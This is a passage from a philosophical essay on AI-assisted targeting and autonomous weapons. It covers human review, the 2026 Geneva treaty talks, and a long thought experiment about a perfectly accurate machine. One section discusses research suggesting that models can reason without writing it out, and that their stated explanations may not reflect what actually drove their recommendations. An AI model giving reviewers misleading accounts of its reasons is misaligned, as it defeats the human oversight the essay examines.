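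This is one officer's account, but it illustrates the requirements in practice. He caught the mistakes because he looked at the underlying material and understood it. He also worried that young officers under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions. Concern about AI-assisted weapons has since widened, and in March 2026 a Reuters story carried by ThePrint mentioned their use in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. We can't infer from their use how carefully anyone reviews their suggestions, and armies have obvious reasons to keep that secret.

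### Reasons that the reviewer cannot trust

Reviewers who have no time to study the evidence may rely on the software's own explanation. Older programs often gave them little more than a score. A language model can write a fluent page about why a man seems to be a fighter, and reviewers may mistake that page for a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

Findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, make this less safe. In Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), its researchers conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of those properties is models' need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra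 used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models.

Suppose the officer's software reads hundreds of intercepted messages and recommends attacking a man because he carried a rifle towards an enemy position. The officer checks the video, sees the rifle and approves. But the recommendation may have depended mainly on the man's frequent calls to his brother, who is a fighter. The officer has confirmed that the stated reason is true, but not that it is why the software picked this man. If the calls were the main reason, the software might well have picked him without the rifle, and a reviewer who knew that would want to know what the brothers talked about.

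The study does not show that models give false reasons for targeting, and a model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning is not necessarily hiding anything. People also give incomplete reasons. The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment did not mention the sympathy that seems to have influenced them. But the human reviewer was supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, and may not be able to catch them by reading only the machine's explanation.

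The officer could reduce this problem by reading the original messages instead of the summary, or by running the software again without the phone records to see whether it still recommends the man. A machine may be easier to test than a judge in this respect, because nobody can rerun a judge with one fact removed. But these checks take time and require access to the system, so an officer with twenty seconds and two buttons cannot make them.

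### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have been trying to write down how much human involvement autonomous weapons require. On 21 November 2026, the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that they instead gave their expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. The states will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

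The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most states want. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss diplomat who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

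The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The draft that states were discussing in March 2026 centred on "context appropriate human judgment and control". According to the ICRC, paragraph 36 of the later 2026 draft requires human judgement and control and sets out four specific measures for putting this into practice. Human Rights Watch urged states in September to keep that paragraph.

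The draft does not appear to require a human decision about each target. It would ban some autonomous weapons, such as those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, and regulate the rest. A rule that a person must select every target would ban all weapons that select their own, leaving none to regulate. The phrase "context appropriate" also implies that the amount of control may vary. An officer who activated a machine for ten minutes on an empty desert road might satisfy the requirement without seeing the man it killed.

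In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that negotiators had deleted the draft's requirement that the weapon's effects be predictable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. Paragraph 39(c) of the later draft again contains requirements of this kind. They would help a reviewer who has time to use them, but they do not ensure that the reviewer has enough time.

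The draft's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves a larger gap, because it excludes systems that only recommend targets. Lavender, as the officers described it, was such a system. The EU court closed a similar gap for credit scores by treating a score as the decision when lenders relied on it heavily enough. Without an equivalent rule for targeting, the draft's rules on human judgement and control might not apply to an army whose officers approve each name in twenty seconds and send ordinary aircraft to carry out the strikes.

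## What remains of the demand if the machine never makes a mistake?

An officer with twenty seconds and two buttons is there mainly to catch the machine's mistakes. To find out whether he serves any other purpose, suppose that the machine on the road is now perfectly accurate, meaning that it never attacks anyone it is not permitted to attack.

### What the machine never gets wrong

Stipulating that the machine never makes a mistake requires a standard for who may not be attacked. On McMahan's view, invaders may not kill the people defending a country against them, so a morally perfect machine would never fire at a defender for an invader. The law of war is a more useful standard because it lets armies on both sides use the machine. The standard must also leave out any right to have a human make the decision. Otherwise the machine would make a mistake whenever it fired, and its critics would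 win by definition.

A machine that never fired would make no mistakes, so assume that this one also finds fighters about as well as soldiers do. It may still kill civilians incidentally, because the proportionality rule forbids only excessive harm.

A machine probably could not be perfectly accurate about what is excessive. There is a correct answer to whether the man on the road is a fighter, but there may not be one to whether three civilian lives are too many to lose in destroying a bridge. Sparrow points out that such a judgement depends on many things, including whether other means would work and whether the attackers will get another chance. A machine could be right about all of them and still have to decide how many lives the bridge is worth.

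If there is one correct number, a perfect machine could find it. But the test in the Galić case is only what a reasonable person would have expected and decided, and one reasonable commander might destroy the bridge while another waited. A machine could always stay within the range of reasonable decisions, but it would need something other than accuracy to choose among them. And if Asaro is right that people partly set these values by weighing them, there is no correct answer for the machine to find until somebody has done the weighing. So unless a single correct answer exists, somebody has to choose, and perfect accuracy doesn't determine who that should be.

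### Accurate, and known to be accurate

A machine can be accurate without anyone knowing it. Simpson and Müller give the example of Mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose regulators accept one such case in every thousand patients. They cannot tell from one patient's hallucinations whether the drug meets that standard. They need the results for everyone who took it, just as they would need a weapon's full record to judge how often it picks the wrong person.

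Even a spotless record gives limited assurance. A machine that picks the wrong person three times in a thousand has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 strikes without a mistake. The record also helps predict future strikes only if they resemble the earlier ones. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, imagines a robot that keeps learning during an occupation and might learn to treat children as threats after a child throws a rock at it. The record itself may be wrong, since an army that counts every dead man as a fighter will record no mistakes even when its weapon kills male civilians.

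People therefore have good reason to demand tests and checks as long as they are unsure of the machine. Nozick would let a threatened person insist on evidence that the machine is reliable, but he would require nothing more once that evidence was good enough. To see whether anything else is owed, we will assume from here on that everyone, including the enemy, knows the machine never makes a mistake.

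### An infallible judge and a private avenger

Suppose a lawfully appointed judge knows, without hearing any evidence, what every defendant did, why they did it and what they deserve. She sentences Ana, the cashier, to exactly the two months she deserves and posts her the order. Ana never sees a courtroom. Most people would probably feel that the judge has treated Ana badly by giving her no chance to speak, even though the sentence is right and the judge has the authority to pass it.

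It is harder to say what Ana would have added by speaking for herself. The judge already knew that she regarded the money as unpaid wages, and gave this the weight it deserved. If respect means letting a person's view count, as Waldron thinks, then Ana's view did count, even though she had no chance to put it herself.

Failing to consult someone can matter even when asking them would not change the decision. Suppose a woman knows that her husband would agree to rent a certain flat, and signs the lease for both of them without asking him. He likes the flat, but he can still complain. His complaint is stronger than Ana's because the decision was partly his, whereas Ana has no veto over her sentence. Her complaint still seems real, though modest. A sceptic such as Alexander could again attribute that impression to our experience of fallible judges.

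Suppose a private avenger knows with the same certainty who murdered his brother and how many years in prison the murderer deserves, and he locks the man in his cellar for exactly that long. This seems much worse than what the judge did. The avenger held no hearing, but holding one would barely help. Even if he first spent a week listening to everything the murderer had to say and considered it fairly, most people would still deny that he may lock anyone in a cellar.

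He lacks authority. He wrongs the community by taking over its job, but the murderer can complain too, much as a debtor can complain if a stranger collects the exact amount she owes to somebody else.

| | Accuracy | Authority | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible judge, no hearing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avenger, no hearing | Yes | No | No |
| Avenger who listens first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soldier on the road | Usually | Yes | No |
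| Perfect machine on the road | Yes | Disputed | No |

The soldier gives the fighter no voice either, so only authority could make the difference.

Asaro argues that authority to kill cannot pass to a machine. Armies delegate it from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and a responsible human holds it at every level. Anyone who delegates the duty to judge whether force is appropriate must give it to another responsible agent and oversee that agent, and a machine is not a responsible agent. This is a good reason to say that the officer on the road keeps both the authority and the responsibility. But he can keep them while using the machine as his instrument, as he would use a missile, whereas the avenger had no authority to begin with.

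In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest another possibility, that killing by machine disrespects its targets because it violates a "martial contract" between human combatants. If soldiers may kill each other only because they share such an understanding, a machine might fall outside it. The perfect machine would then resemble the avenger, because it would identify its target correctly but have no standing to kill him. This would explain how a machine that never makes a mistake could still wrong its targets. But the contract's terms are hard to establish, since no soldier has signed it, and navies used the CAPTOR mine for years without anyone complaining that it violated such a contract.

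### Which demands survive?

Seven demands have come up in the arguments about courts and weapons. They fare differently once everybody knows that the decider is never wrong.

| Demand | In war | In court |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Lapses | Lapses |
| Individual evidence | The machine already meets it | The judge already meets it |
| A hearing | Lapses, except perhaps for a warning | Survives |
| Reasons | Survive, but for other people's benefit | Survive |
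| Later review | Survives as a check on those in charge | Survives as a check on those in charge |
| A human decider | Survives where no answer is correct | Survives if judges must be open to judgement |
| Discretion to spare | Survives, but the target has no claim to it | Survives, but the offender has no claim to it |

A machine that never makes a mistake must still look at the man, because that is how it gets the answer right. But a second check by somebody else has no use, just as the better camera was no use to a soldier who was already certain. Similarly, nobody needs to cross-examine witnesses to inform a judge who already knows which of them are lying.

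A machine that could never be wrong could not rely on a head count of fighters at the compound, because the first man to walk out might be the civilian. It would need individual evidence, which would be different if the man were a civilian. Enoch and colleagues ask the same of good evidence. This argument assumes that "never makes a mistake" means more than an unbroken run of luck, since a machine that attacked one man from the compound, happened to kill a fighter and never fired again would also have a perfect record.

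*A hearing.* Ana's modest complaint against the infallible judge still applies here. Nothing the fighter could say about his status would improve the machine's decision, so that reason for hearing him disappears. But a warning would give him a chance to stop being a target, which accuracy about his current status does not. When a warning would disadvantage nobody, the case for it is therefore as strong for a perfect machine as for a poor one. Some people would call this a duty not to kill needlessly and deny that it is procedural.

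Ana has to serve her sentence, so she has an interest in understanding the reasons for it, however certain the judge is. The fighter will be dead, but his family and the attackers' own parliament may want to know why he was killed. The machine's report could state that he raised a rifle towards the checkpoint at six minutes past two. But a machine that attacks only fighters could still give a false account of how it recognised each one, so anyone who wants its reasons also needs a guarantee that those accounts are true.

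*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) counts the possibility of appealing to a human judge among the important legal safeguards. If the first decision is always right, an appeal has nothing to correct. But a government could still use an unerring machine to fight a war it had no right to start, or order it to kill only those enemy fighters who belong to a hated minority. Every victim would be a lawful target in the stipulated sense, so somebody has to examine the orders as well. A second machine could do some of this, provided that the government under review did not control it.

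*A human decider.* Huq would ask only for a well-calibrated machine, which an infallible one would be. The argument from role reversal still holds in court, because the machine could not stand trial. It is weaker in war, where the officer who activated the machine can also be attacked. The demand for a human is most persuasive for decisions like the one about the bridge. If there is no correct number of civilian deaths to accept, whoever picks the number exercises power over those civilians for the state, and there is a good case for giving that power to a person who can be dismissed or put on trial. That person could perhaps set a limit in advance. This argument doesn't apply to an empty road, where the only question is whether the man is a fighter.

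Accuracy does not weaken the demand for discretion to spare people, because this demand concerns people who may lawfully be attacked. Leveringhaus argues that pity or mercy can make it better not to kill a combatant who has no moral claim against being killed, since "rights do not always tell the whole moral story". He does not say that the machine violates anything owed to the combatant, so he accepts that saving enough lives could justify losing the freedom to spare. Shany and Shereshevsky allow something similar. Leveringhaus sets a high standard for that justification, though, and puts the burden of proof on the weapons' defenders.

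### What would fifty deaths buy?

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, each killing one person. Soldiers doing their honest best would pick the wrong person 50 times, and the machine never would. The soldiers may not have broken any law, because some mistakes are reasonable. But the 50 deaths are wrongful in the sense that these people had done nothing to lose their protection.

If the army insists on human decisions, 50 civilians die who would otherwise have lived. Anyone who defends this by weighing the wrongs has to say how much worse it is for a fighter to die without a human decision than with one. If that added wrong is *w*, measured as a fraction of a wrongful death, the total for the 1,000 fighters the machine kills is 1,000 × *w*, which exceeds 50 only if *w* is more than one twentieth. If a civilian killed by mistake loses forty years of life, a twentieth of that loss is two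 years. Being chosen by a machine would then have to be about as bad for a fighter who is going to die anyway as losing two years of life.

Some defenders may find that plausible, but they might not want to add up complaints. Many people who believe in rights deny that any number of small wrongs can outweigh a death, just as curing any number of headaches would not justify killing someone. If we instead compare people one at a time, a civilian whom a soldier kills by mistake has a far stronger complaint than a fighter whom a machine lawfully kills.

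Others refuse to weigh at all. Heller quotes a study in which Daniele Amoroso and others hold that no technical improvement could override the demands of dignity. He also quotes the lawyer Robin Geiss, who suggests that the irrationality in a human decision to kill might give it some moral substance. Heller thinks that nobody can rebut such views and that one simply accepts or rejects their premises. But we can still ask whether a rule that allows no weighing fits this case. A ban on torture can hold even if torturing one prisoner would save fifty people, partly because someone else would be killing the fifty. Here the army itself kills the fifty civilians, so a rule against wronging people restricts the army whichever method it chooses.

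A defender can reply that the soldiers kill civilians by accident, whereas the army would hand fighters over to a machine on purpose. The difference matters, but the army would also be choosing its soldiers on purpose, knowing they will kill about fifty people the machine would have spared. Sparrow suggests that perfection may be the right standard for protecting civilians, because an army cannot excuse killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. He uses this argument against machines that are merely better than soldiers, but it favors a perfect machine over soldiers, since only the machine would meet his standard.

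The defender's best answer is Asaro's proposal that the machine advise and a person decide. If an attack goes ahead only when the machine and a soldier both approve it, the machine blocks all fifty mistakes, and a person has decided on the killing of every fighter who dies. But suppose the soldier wrongly refuses to attack thirty fighters, who then get away. If one in ten of them later kills somebody, three people die. The right to a human decision would then have to justify about three deaths, plus any other harm the delay causes.

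The critic's best reply is that a human often cannot take part. Sparrow himself explains why armies want autonomy. To stay hidden, a submarine must avoid sending signals, an enemy can jam radio links or destroy satellites, and some air combat leaves only seconds to decide. In such cases, the army must let the machine act alone, send soldiers into danger or hold back. A defender of the demand who rules out the machine has to accept one of the other two options. If the army sends soldiers who have no contact with the machine, fifty civilians may again die.

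The risk to soldiers also matters. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that a state must not expose its troops to unnecessary lethal, moral or psychological risk. It should therefore deploy machines that obey the law of war as well as human-guided weapons do, a test that a perfect machine would easily pass. Asaro answers that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger and removes much of the fear that causes mistakes. This addresses the lethal risk, but someone still bears the burden of deciding to kill. A defender of his view can hardly promise to remove that burden, because Asaro wants the person who decides to take the decision seriously.

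Defenders can also question what causes the fifty deaths. In a case for a total ban published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the author argues that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy and few from rogue soldiers. If so, armies could save many civilians by changing strategy, without using machines. But if a better strategy cut the fifty deaths to ten, an army could adopt both the strategy and the machine, and the defender would still have to justify the remaining ten.

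It is also artificial to fix the number of strikes. The objection to autonomous weapons that Heller finds most persuasive is that fewer casualties would make it easier for democracies to go to war. If having a perfect machine led a government to carry out 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000, the machine would kill no civilians by mistake but 2,000 more fighters. Those extra deaths could be a decisive reason to do without it, but that objection would be to the number of deaths, not to how the machine selected each target.

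### Who would choose the machine?

Simpson and Müller ask what the people at risk could reasonably accept. They imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 by making 19 million people almost completely safe but raising the risk for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. Those million people can object that the policy endangers them for other people's sake. A third policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, which leaves ten expected deaths and makes nobody worse off.

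Simpson and Müller think that an accurate enough machine resembles the third policy, since it protects the attackers' soldiers completely and makes the enemy's civilians safer too. Civilians could accept this even though the soldiers gain more. Simpson and Müller conclude that armies must build a machine that never attacks the wrong person if they can.

Sparrow distrusts arguments based on what civilians prefer. He discusses the claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. In his view such consent is coerced, because people are choosing between two threats. He is right that their preference cannot justify attacking the area. But if an attack is coming anyway, their preference is a good reason to use the method that endangers them less.

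Simpson and Müller leave the enemy's fighters out of their comparison because their working assumption is that fighters have no complaint. The machine leaves the fighters worse off, since the fifty strikes that would have hit civilians now hit fighters. Most would presumably rather face soldiers, who make mistakes and sometimes show mercy. That preference does little to establish a right, because they would also rather face soldiers with poor eyesight. Some might choose the machine because, as Heller mentions, it would not kill out of racial hatred and would spare its victims the anguish of pleading with somebody who could let them live but won't.

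To set these interests aside, suppose people must choose before they know whether they will be fighters or civilians. A district has 2,000 fighters and 8,000 civilians, and an enemy army will carry out its 1,000 strikes there.

| Chance of being killed | Soldiers decide | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| A fighter | 47.5% | 50% |
| A civilian | 0.625% | 0% |
| Someone who does not yet know which she will be | 10% | 10% |

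Someone who cared only about surviving would have no reason to prefer either method, because the same number of people die. (If the army stopped once it had killed 950 fighters, the machine would lower her risk to 9.5%.) The better reason to choose the machine is that people can make themselves safe from its strikes by staying out of the fighting, whereas the soldiers might kill them whatever they did. This safety is worth less to someone who expects her government to conscript her.

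The job seekers in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's experiment valued human involvement highly, but they were choosing how an employer would treat them, and they expected to be alive to learn the result. Someone choosing for the district might still accept some risk of dying as a civilian so that, if she turned out to be a fighter, a person would decide whether to kill her. She might accept it because she hopes that the person would spare her. If she expects to die either way, she has to believe that a human decision is worth having even if she never knows that anyone made it.
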